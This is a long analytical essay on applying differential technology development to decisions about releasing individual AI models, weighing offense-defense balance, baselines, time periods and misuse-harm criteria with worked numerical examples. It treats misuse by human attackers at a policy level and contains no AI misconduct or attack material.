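# Judging whether a single AI model release favors defense or offense

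## Differential technology development and why it is applied to releases

Differential technology development is a strategy of influencing the order in which new technologies arrive, so that those that reduce a risk come before those that raise it. Most writing on it concerns research funding and regulation over many years. The same reasoning might apply to an AI developer's narrower decision about how to release a single trained model. For example, a model could help people who protect computer networks or watch for dangerous pathogens, but also help the people they are guarding against. The developer can publish the model for anyone to download, run it as a service with safeguards, give it to a chosen few, or withhold it, and would like to know which option favors defense.

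A model is dual use if the same capability serves both harmful and beneficial ends. Releasing such a model may shift the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend in a given domain. A release favors defense if the expected harm from misuse is lower than it would be under a stated alternative, such as waiting six months.

### From Bostrom's principle to "risk-sensitive innovation"

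The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development because he was pessimistic about bans. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that if a technology promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, somebody will probably build it even if it is illegal. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. Governments and funders can still affect how fast different lines of work move and, sometimes, which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant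 deploying defenses before many independent powers could attack, because a technology that many already share is very hard to contain.

In the same paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it would shorten the dangerous period before defenses against nanotechnology exist. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that this follows only if superintelligence helps defense more than offense. He also suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an application of the principle, and wonders how much such judgments depend on whichever risk people happen to be discussing.

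Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* restated the proposal as a general principle and applied it to AI policy. The principle does not settle cases by itself. Betz (2017) maps the book's arguments in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and shows that the principle supports both sides of the debate over whether to slow down the enhancement of human intelligence. Enhancement is one route to a dangerous superintelligence, but smarter people would also be better at controlling one, so the answer depends on which effect is larger.

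*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into the academic literature on responsible innovation, a field that had mostly tried to shape technologies one at a time. The paper used climate policy as a precedent, since governments had advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others to limit the harm from emissions. The preprint's first subtitle presented the approach as a "principle", but by December 2023 it was more modestly presented as a "consideration", one way to generate policy options that would then need a broader assessment. The work was published in the journal *Science and Public Policy* as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), which describes using the interactions between technologies to reduce specific risks across a whole portfolio of them.

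In a summary of the preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies reduce the danger it poses without changing it. Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk.

Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples in a separate book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. The chapter's example of a safety technology is permissive action links, the coded locks that from the 1960s made it harder to fire a nuclear weapon without authority. The military resented them and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often do little when engineers add them late. The chapter's defensive example is the seat belt, which is slightly confusing because a seat belt is part of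 the car. A vaccine fits the definition better, because it protects people and leaves the pathogen unchanged. Solar power, which replaces coal, is a substitute.

These categories fit some of the technologies around an AI model quite well. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is a safety technology, a repair to a hospital's software is a defensive technology, and a narrower model that does the useful job without the dangerous capability is a substitute. The general-purpose model itself is none of the three. It can help produce all of them, and it can also help an attacker.

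### Why order matters if everything arrives anyway

The principle rests on what Sandberg, following Bostrom, calls the technology completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Sandberg concedes that this is literally false because the universe is finite and nobody will ever build most possible machines. The relevant claim is the weaker one that if a capability is feasible and somebody wants it, somebody will eventually get it.

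Sandberg tests this against the history of bans and finds a mixed record, with no ban in the survey completely effective. Bans have tended to work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one body decides and enforces. They have tended to fail where the technology is light and easy to spread, incentives are strong, and many parties have a say. US export controls on advanced encryption in the 1990s largely failed because algorithms and code are portable.

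Training a leading AI model is relatively easy to control because it takes data centers that are large, expensive and hard to hide. But training produces a file, and once that file is public, it is about as hard to control as encryption code was.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A lock on a front door is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suggests that public opposition may have delayed or stopped some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, even without a law against them. This objection doesn't refute the conjecture, which is only about what happens eventually. But it does change what a policymaker should conclude, because a delay of decades may be enough.

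If the conjecture is even roughly right, the main question is when a technology will arrive, rather than whether it will. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that protective technologies should ideally come before the destructive ones they protect against. Where that is impossible, the gap should be as short as possible, so that other countermeasures or luck can cover it. Suppose attackers will have some capability in month 12 and defenders will have protection in place by month 18, leaving six months of exposure. A release that brings the attackers' capability forward to month 6 and the protection forward to month 9 cuts the exposure to three months, even though the danger starts sooner. If the protection comes forward only to month 15, the exposure grows to nine months.

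Timing also determines who holds a technology first and what the world is like when it arrives. *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in the introductory compilation *Differential technological development*, argues that these circumstances shape a technology's impact and that policy can change them. The book was answering an objection familiar from debates about AI releases, that restraint is futile because someone else will do the same thing anyway. Bostrom observes that researchers almost never make this argument when a government offers to increase their funding. The argument also leaves out how soon someone else would act. Holding back a model achieves little if a rival would publish an equal one next week, but if the rival is two years behind, defenders have two years to work.

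Bostrom notes that changing the order in which technologies are developed is not a solution on its own where adequate protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage even once the technology is mature. In such domains defense never catches up, so delay only postpones the danger.

### The two conditions

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach can be used only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and can change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are sometimes possible.

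Foresight is the harder of the two. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret and let it be published. American engineers found it, translated it and used it in the US stealth bomber project. Sandberg describes this as a failure of anticipation, but it was also a bad release decision by people whose job was to judge what should stay secret.

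Sandberg still considers foresight possible, and easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists could tell from the energy of nuclear reactions, long before anyone built a bomb, that nuclear weapons would be far more powerful than conventional ones. Gradual improvement also helps, because experience with earlier versions carries over. Slow or controlled spread helps too, because it gives people time to observe the effects and respond. But Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and usually mixed.

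Solar power is the best evidence on timing. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total amount shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth. Persistent investment, which began well before solar could compete with other sources on cost, paid for the early part of that decline. Sandberg treats the Manhattan and Apollo projects as poorer guides because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. In the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues maintained that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters for AI models that are already public.

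### From a portfolio to a single release

The principle originally concerned the order in which to develop many technologies over many years. A release is one event involving a technology that already exists, so the developer can no longer slow its invention but can still decide who gets to use it and when. Applied to a release, the principle therefore concerns the order in which users get access to the same technology, with defenders, if all goes well, ahead of attackers.

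That ordering depends on the release form, meaning what the developer makes available and to whom. Four forms cover most cases:

- **Open weights.** The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behavior. Anyone can download them, run the model and modify it, and the developer cannot recall them.
- **A guarded public service.** The model stays on computers that the developer controls, and the public sends it requests. The developer can filter those requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and tighten the rules later.
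- **Access for vetted users.** Only people or organizations that the developer has checked can use the model.
- **A paper without the model.** The developer describes the method and results, and anyone who wants the capability has to rebuild it.

A single release meets the two conditions better than one might expect. The developer can test the finished model before deciding, which nobody could do with nanotechnology in 2002. Three of the four forms also keep the model's spread slow or controlled to some degree, which is one of the circumstances in which Sandberg expects foresight to work. The developer also sets its own release date, though it can't set other developers' dates. Foresight is weakest for general-purpose models, which are often the ones that most need a judgment.

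The presence of other developers creates the problem Sandberg discusses as the unilateralist's curse. When any one actor can make something happen for the whole world, the most optimistic actor determines whether it happens. Suppose twenty developers hold comparable models, publishing the weights would do net harm, and each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Real developers watch one another and share some evidence, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The same logic helps protective projects, because only one funder out of many has to see a project's value.

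There is some precedent for applying the idea to individual decisions. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Panoptic dual-use management*, Sandbrink argues that project-by-project oversight of virus research works for the most dangerous experiments but misses risks spread thinly across many projects and tools. One proposed remedy is for funders to use dual-use risk as a tiebreaker between projects that are close to being funded. Judging which of two projects carries less risk is much easier than establishing whether either is good for security overall. Choosing between a guarded service and open weights for the same model is a similar comparison, although the stakes can be much higher.

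Applying the idea to individual releases also avoids part of Nielsen's main objection, which is that well-informed people disagree about what counts as defensive. A country with a missile shield might feel freer to strike first, and an attacker can benefit from a vaccine by withholding it from the other side. Whether these technologies are defensive depends on who has them and what they can do with them, and for an AI model the form of release largely determines both. Nielsen advises having independent people with different backgrounds make such assessments and repeat them regularly. A developer can act on a changed assessment if it runs the model as a guarded service, but once it has released the weights it can only publish a warning.

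Three domains provide examples for this judgment. In DNA synthesis screening, DNA providers check orders and customers to avoid making dangerous sequences. Sandberg names better screening as a direct use of differential technology development. Protein and genome design relies on biological design tools, which are specialized models that predict or propose biological sequences. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, treats these tools as a separate class of risk from language models such as GPT-4. Software vulnerability discovery is the search for flaws that defenders could repair or intruders could exploit. In this domain, the AI company Anthropic chose a restricted release for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

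## Setting up the comparison: which threat, which baseline, which period

The statement "this release favors defense" is neither true nor false until someone specifies four things: the threat and the attackers behind it, the baseline (what the developer would otherwise do), the period over which harm counts, and the measure of harm. Two people who agree about everything a model can do can still reach opposite verdicts if they specify these differently. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces disagreements about the misuse of open models to a similar cause. Earlier studies had looked at different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

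### Expected harm with and without the release

The verdict is a subtraction:

*expected misuse harm under the release − expected misuse harm under the baseline*

The release favors defense if the result is negative and offense if it is positive. For any one threat, expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage from a success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar breakdown for cyberattacks, but splits the attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. It calls growth in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and growth in the chance of success "efficacy uplift".

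Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws is considering three options for the coming year. Every successful attack does the same damage, so we can measure harm by counting them.

| Option | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Release it to the public | 150 | 6% | 9 |
| Give it to defenders first | 100 | 7% | 7 |

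Public release favors defense compared with withholding the model (9 successful attacks rather than 10), but favors offense compared with giving it to defenders first (9 rather than 7). Public release also brings 50% more attempted attacks than either alternative, so security staff would be busier and might reasonably feel that the release had made things worse. It still leads to fewer successful attacks than withholding because each attempt is only 0.6 times as likely to succeed, which makes the total 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as large.

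The margin is thin, because at a 6 percent chance of success, 167 attempts instead of 150 would produce ten successes and cancel the advantage. A rise of about 11 percent in the average damage per success would also cancel it, though the example assumes no such rise.

Defenders' work affects the result mostly by changing the chance that an attack succeeds. If that chance had stayed at 10 percent after the public release, the 150 attempts would have produced 15 successes and the verdict would have flipped. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the time raised total risk in seven of them, but they did not model how defenders might respond, which is a serious gap if their estimates are used for a release decision. Their baseline was attackers with little or no AI, which is rarely an alternative that a developer can choose. For eight of the nine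 scenarios, the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and they recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Naming the threat and the attackers

The threat has to be fairly specific because, as Corsi, Kilian and Mallah point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a model can favor offense in one area and defense in another. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, but "criminal gangs extorting money from small hospitals" is closer to something an assessor could estimate. Specifying the threat is the first of six steps in Kapoor and colleagues' framework for assessing open models, as listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The assessor then looks at the existing risk, the existing defenses and what the release would add.

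Whether a release favors defense or offense can depend on which attackers are considered. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) separates nation-states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders, who differ widely in skill and money. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of release decisions, more simply divides attackers into sophisticated and opportunistic. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model, train a copy from its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers have few of these options and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Withholding a model may therefore do little to slow a state agency while keeping the capability away from thousands of less able people.

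In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recommend looking at the whole population of wrongdoers and warn against picking out the most capable actors. Considering only the state agency would go against this advice, even though it is the most alarming attacker and the one least affected by withholding.

The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone who can download a model can use it. The Chinese company Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3, a model whose weights it published in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that for the largest open models, the added risk of misuse comes mainly from attackers with substantial resources. But the same hardware requirement would stop a small hospital from using the model to protect itself.

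### Choosing the baseline

Developers already make such comparisons, which they call "marginal risk", the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at some baseline, but they do not agree on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give four examples: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes more broadly between a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

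OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI tested its practical knowledge of biological work that could be misused. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. gpt-oss seems to add little compared with the other open models, but it could add a lot compared with a world where a novice would have to find a willing expert.

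The right baseline depends on what the developer wants to find out. Choosing between releasing now and waiting means comparing two futures. Existing models are in both, so leaving them out of the baseline would attribute to the release harm that it does not cause. But existing models make a poor baseline for judging whether the total risk is acceptable, because small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each raise expected harm by 5 percent over the level just before, together they raise it by 63 percent.

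The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and says that companies or regulators must set a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they analyze marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to justifying one open-weight release by comparing it with the last, since nobody can withdraw either model afterward. The verdict defined here must be paired with such a threshold, because a release can favor defense while the total risk is still far too high.

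Withholding is also a poor choice as the only baseline. In the invented example, a developer who compared public release only with withholding would publish, and would miss the better option of releasing to defenders first. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all available disclosure strategies. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares public release, an embargo and early access for defenders in a model of release timing.

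### "Someone else will publish anyway"

The argument Bostrom was answering, that restraint is futile, is a claim about the baseline. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI was releasing in stages, and published their version. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile.

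Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should not consider whether others will publish anyway, and should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten developers hold similar models and each predicts that one of the others will publish, each will conclude that its own release changes little, and all ten will publish. Each is right about its own release, but the prediction comes true because they all act on it.

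Some company policies already use similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

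A second dangerous model adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider these conditions doubtful. The first can fail because the more dangerous model is obscure. The third is the least likely to hold, since two models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker than either alone.

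Commey's model makes the argument more precise by replacing "anyway" with a rate for each group. Suppose a group finds adequate substitutes for a withheld model at an average rate λ per year, and the model is worth q to that group. Then, compared with withholding, immediate release adds *q × e^(−λt)* to the group's expected capability *t* years later. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of withholding, about 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute, and release would give them access. If the model is equally useful to both groups, the defenders gain more.

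Opportunistic attackers complicate this result because their rate is close to zero, so almost all would gain something they would not otherwise have had. The argument that someone will publish anyway may be nearly true for a state agency but nearly false for a teenager with a grudge. Commey also stresses that nobody has measured these rates.

Shevlane and Dafoe's rule also has a drawback, because a developer that follows it while its rivals publish may deprive defenders of a useful model and keep very little from attackers. It seems better to calculate the verdict twice, once with a forecast of rivals' choices and once as if every developer with a comparable model made the same choice. If publishing favors defense in the first calculation and offense in the second, the developers have a coordination problem, and an agreement or regulation could leave everyone safer. Anthropic's policy of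 May 2025 partly reflected this. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, but also committed it to making the case for regulation to the US government.

### Fixing the period

A release can look bad after six months and good after a year. Suppose that in the invented example, seven of the nine successful attacks after public release came in the first half of the year, while the ten under withholding were spread evenly. The release would have caused two extra successful attacks by six months but prevented one over the full year. This pattern is plausible for software flaws, because an attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and wait for people to install it.

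The period also affects which side gains more capability. In one of Commey's examples, the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, but attackers find substitutes four times as fast, at a rate of 2 per year against 0.5. One year after release, the release has added 0.68 units of capability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders. After two years, the figures are 0.09 and 0.37, because by then nearly all the attackers would have had a substitute without the release. The defenders' gain becomes the larger one after about 13 months. These figures measure the capability added on a given date, not the harm accumulated by then, so the damage done in the first year still counts.

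Over long periods, forecasts get worse, other models arrive, and it becomes harder to attribute anything to one release. Short periods are especially misleading for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights. A reasonable compromise is to state a main period, a longer one, and the events that would reopen the assessment. The triggers Commey suggests include new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections.

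### What counts as harm

Even with the threat, baseline and period settled, people mean different things by the offense-defense balance. Lohn lists several meanings from the literature on cyber conflict: how tempting it is for rivals to attack each other, how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, how far a weaker country can coerce a stronger one, and how much inconvenience defense imposes on everybody. These can move in different directions. For example, a release might reduce the damage from attacks but force defenders to spend twice as much.

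Spending is especially hard to use as a measure because published cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude. Lohn reviews nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense, and 48 other claims about its character, and concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense overall.

This objection is strong against any general claim that AI favors defense, but weaker against a verdict on one release, which needs only one stated measure. The verdict here uses damage from misuse, and an assessor can report defenders' costs separately. Choosing damage is still a value judgment, and someone who cares most about stability between nuclear powers could reasonably choose another measure.

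Expected damage can also hide the risk of rare disasters. An average includes them in principle, but Murray and colleagues concede that people find it hard to estimate extreme outcomes intuitively. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. For threats such as engineered pathogens, that figure probably deserves more weight than the average.

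Lohn also argues that the shift in the balance matters more than its current level. A release can help defenders even if attackers have the advantage in a domain both before and after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity. If so, a release could still favor defense there by helping people detect outbreaks more than it helps them cause outbreaks.

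The balance can shift toward defense even as total harm increases. In the invented example, the fall from 10 percent to 6 percent means each attack is harder to carry out successfully, which most people would call a shift toward defense. But if the number of attempts had doubled to 200, there would have been 12 successes, up from 10, and more harm than before. On access, Commey makes the related point that a release can narrow the gap between powerful and weak actors while increasing the total dangerous capability in circulation.

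Another difficulty, raised by Corsi and colleagues, is that the offense-defense balance comes from the study of two opposing states, whereas an AI release affects society as a whole, through regulation, international tensions and how people adapt the model. They therefore treat society as the affected party. The subtraction can account for much of this, because it counts harm to anyone from any attacker in the stated threat. "Attackers" and "defenders" are roles, so the same company can be the victim of an attack and later supply a security update.

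Adding up across threats is much harder. Murray and colleagues note that a decision-maker would like to know the effect on total cyber risk, but that the researchers often had to narrow their scenarios to make the estimates more accurate. A developer will probably have several verdicts, some favoring offense and others defense, and will have to weigh them by how much damage each threat could do. The subtraction also handles indirect effects badly. If a release leads two governments to start an arms race, the resulting harm may not appear as misuse of the model.

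Finally, a verdict on misuse does not settle whether to release the model. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the wider benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth, and say their framework should be only one input to a decision. Tse and colleagues list the benefits of open weights separately from the risks. The benefits include outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a less concentrated industry. The risks include accidents, which a misuse verdict also leaves out. For example, users may unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it.

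Defenders can run open-weight models on their own computers to find flaws and respond to attacks. This benefit already lowers attackers' estimated chance of success in the comparison with the baseline, so an assessor who also lists it separately will count it twice.

### Whether a single release is the right unit

A single release may be too small a unit for a principle about portfolios, because much of its effect may come through later work. Shevlane and Dafoe again use GPT-2 as an example. One objection to OpenAI's caution was that GPT-2's text was hard to direct and so of little use for automated disinformation. Later models soon began to remove that weakness by letting users specify details such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that researchers should judge a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it.

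This is a good reason to widen what the assessor counts, but not to give up assessing individual releases. Somebody has to decide whether to publish each model, and a principle that applied only to portfolios would not help them. The assessor can include harm from modified versions and successors that would not otherwise exist during the period. For open weights, such harm could be a large part of the total, and it will often be the least certain part.

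The unit of comparison can also be a release policy. A developer might compare "publish every model's weights after a year" with "publish none", using the same subtraction. This would count small increases in risk that add up over many releases, and would give the developer more than one case to learn from. But a policy that is right on average can be wrong for the next model, especially if that model is much more capable than the earlier ones.

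## Criteria for deciding which side gains more

Shevlane and Dafoe set out the facts about attackers, defenders and possible fixes that an assessor needs to estimate how a release would change the number of attacks and their chance of success. Their framework was written for the publication of AI research, which can include code, data and trained models, so it needs little change for a model release. It builds on earlier work about secrecy. For example, Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel studied when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. They found that the answer depends on how likely the terrorists are to know the information already, and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix more weaknesses.

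### What attackers gain

A release adds little for attackers who would have had the capability anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might work it out themselves, get it from one another, or wait for another researcher to publish, though Shevlane and Dafoe would leave the last possibility out of the decision. The most direct evidence would be an attempt to rebuild the model on an attacker's budget. Failing that, an assessor can look at what an equal model costs to train, how many likely attackers have the people and hardware, and what anyone can already download. A successful rebuild would not prove that attackers could have developed the model themselves, since many people may be able to recreate a model from a paper without being able to come up with the idea in it.

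To benefit from a release, attackers must also notice it, understand it and have the means to use it. A controlled trial could test this by recruiting people with roughly the attackers' skills, giving some of them the model and the others only what is already available, and comparing how far each group gets on a harmless stand-in task. The result would apply only to people like the participants, so a trial with undergraduates would be little help in predicting what a state laboratory could do.

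A separate criterion, which Shevlane and Dafoe call sufficiency, is how much the attacker must add to the release. Some releases contain everything needed to do harm, while others still require money, materials and knowledge from elsewhere. An assessor can list the remaining steps and ask specialists which is the hardest. Their answer can become outdated if someone else later publishes a tool that makes that step easy.

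The framework also covers the transfer of defensive knowledge to attackers, as when a published detector shows them how to avoid detection.

### The Goldilocks zone

Together, these factors imply that some less capable attackers gain more than the most capable ones. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why attackers in the middle matter. It multiplies the chance that an attacker can use the model by the chance that the attacker would otherwise lack an equally good one, assuming the two are independent.

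| Attacker | Can use it | Would otherwise lack it | Release makes a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Criminal group | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Lone amateur | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The zone of attackers who gain extends to even the strongest if almost nobody could have made the discovery, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case". It extends to less skilled attackers when the result takes little skill to apply, as with ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw. If an easy interface raised the amateur's chance of using the model from 5 percent to 50 percent, an amateur would gain slightly more than a criminal group, and there are probably far more amateurs.

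Parts of the same release can help different groups. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write their own from the paper. Trained weights help people who could not afford the training.

As with attackers, a release helps defenders most if those who matter for the stated threat can use the model but are unlikely to find the same insights themselves. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe expected large technology companies to do much of the defending against AI misuse on their own platforms. Facebook employed many AI researchers and was more likely than most to find a relevant insight by itself, so it would have learned relatively little from publication. A small hospital, by contrast, may be unable to use the model at all.

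### What defenders gain

Defenders can learn from a release how to build a protection, or only that they need one. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse the technology. An assessor can learn a good deal by asking defenders, in confidence, what they already know and what they are working on.

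Defenders' ability to use the model matters as much as attackers' does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that defenders have difficulty trusting unreliable AI tools in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. An attacker can still use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital cannot install a software fix that might crash its patient records system. Trials on defenders' real systems would give better evidence than a benchmark score of whether they can use the model.

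The next factor is how many people or organizations will work on a solution because of the release, not counting those that would have done the same work anyway. Budgets, signed commitments, and the response to earlier disclosures are reasonable evidence.

More people looking for a solution will not help if none exists. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest checking whether a fairly superficial change would remove the weakness or whether it is part of how the system works. They also ask whether defenders can detect the attack, whether detecting it is enough to stop or deter it, and whether it is so powerful that it would overwhelm any defense. Unlike a promising research program, a fix that has survived testing by people trying to defeat it would largely settle whether a solution exists.

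Finally, the fix has to reach the people who need it. One company can change its own website centrally, but replacing the locks in a city takes thousands of separate decisions. The best evidence of how quickly a fix will spread is how quickly the same users adopted earlier ones.

### Why software flaws favor disclosure and locks do not

These factors explain why Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosing software flaws often helps defense. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw without help, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. They therefore gain little from publication that they would not have learned anyway, at least if the software maker has had time to prepare the patch.

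Research on how to make a dangerous virus is different because a vaccine may be very hard to develop. There is still none for HIV. If scientists could develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time, publication might favor defense after all.

Publishing a weakness in physical locks does little to help defenders, mainly because the fix is expensive to spread. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices, hotels and apartment buildings use. He acknowledged that no simple remedy was completely effective except giving up master keys. Someone would have had to change the locks by hand in each building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, though publishing weaknesses was normal in Blaze's field.

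Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits. They cite a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognize one another by voice, and no patch can change that habit. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

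Releasing a model that finds software flaws is different from disclosing a single flaw, because the model can keep finding new flaws after each one is patched. Patches can fix what it finds, which seems to favor defense, but programmers can fall behind, as the patching backlog of 2026 showed.

### What changes when both sides invest more

A release can give attackers and defenders the same improvement and still change who has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) analyzed this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* with a simple model of the search for zero-days, which are flaws attackers know about before a fix exists.

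Suppose a system has *N* flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find *A* of them, and defenders enough to find *D*. Both search at random, and the defenders fix whatever they find. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days left for the attackers is

*A × (N − D) / N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attackers end up with 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attackers have 25. At 90 they are back to 9, and at 100 they have none. Extra effort by both sides helps the attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defenders, because they have already found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

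A tool that triples the number of flaws each side finds would raise the number of zero-days from 9 to 21 if each side had been finding 10 flaws, but lower it from 21 to 9 if each had been finding 30. An assessor who knows only that the tool helps both sides equally therefore cannot tell whether releasing it would raise or lower the number of zero-days.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern held under more realistic assumptions. They also found that defenders do better than the formula predicts if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Two groups using the same released model may well find many of the same flaws, which is an easily overlooked argument for release. However, the formula counts a flaw as fixed once it is found, and it leaves out new flaws that programmers introduce in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automated flaw discovery to be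 ambiguous. In the long run, they expected it to favor defense if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

This does not hold for every kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient for the pattern:

- Defenders can stop an attack at any point that they cover fully.
- With enough investment, they can cover every point.
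- At lower levels of investment, they leave gaps that attackers can exploit.
- An attack fails overall if it fails at every point.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors start to interfere with one another. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target and defenders fire one at each incoming missile, an average of 2 missiles in 10 get through, or 20 in 100, so growth on both sides helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, so their result for software is not evidence that biological defenses will eventually catch up.

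### Distribution and reach

Corsi and colleagues add factors that concern the model and its release more than the two sides. Their taxonomy has six elements: what the model can do, who has access, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, its safeguards, and the social and political setting. Several overlap with the earlier factors, but two dimensions of how a model spreads are useful additions.

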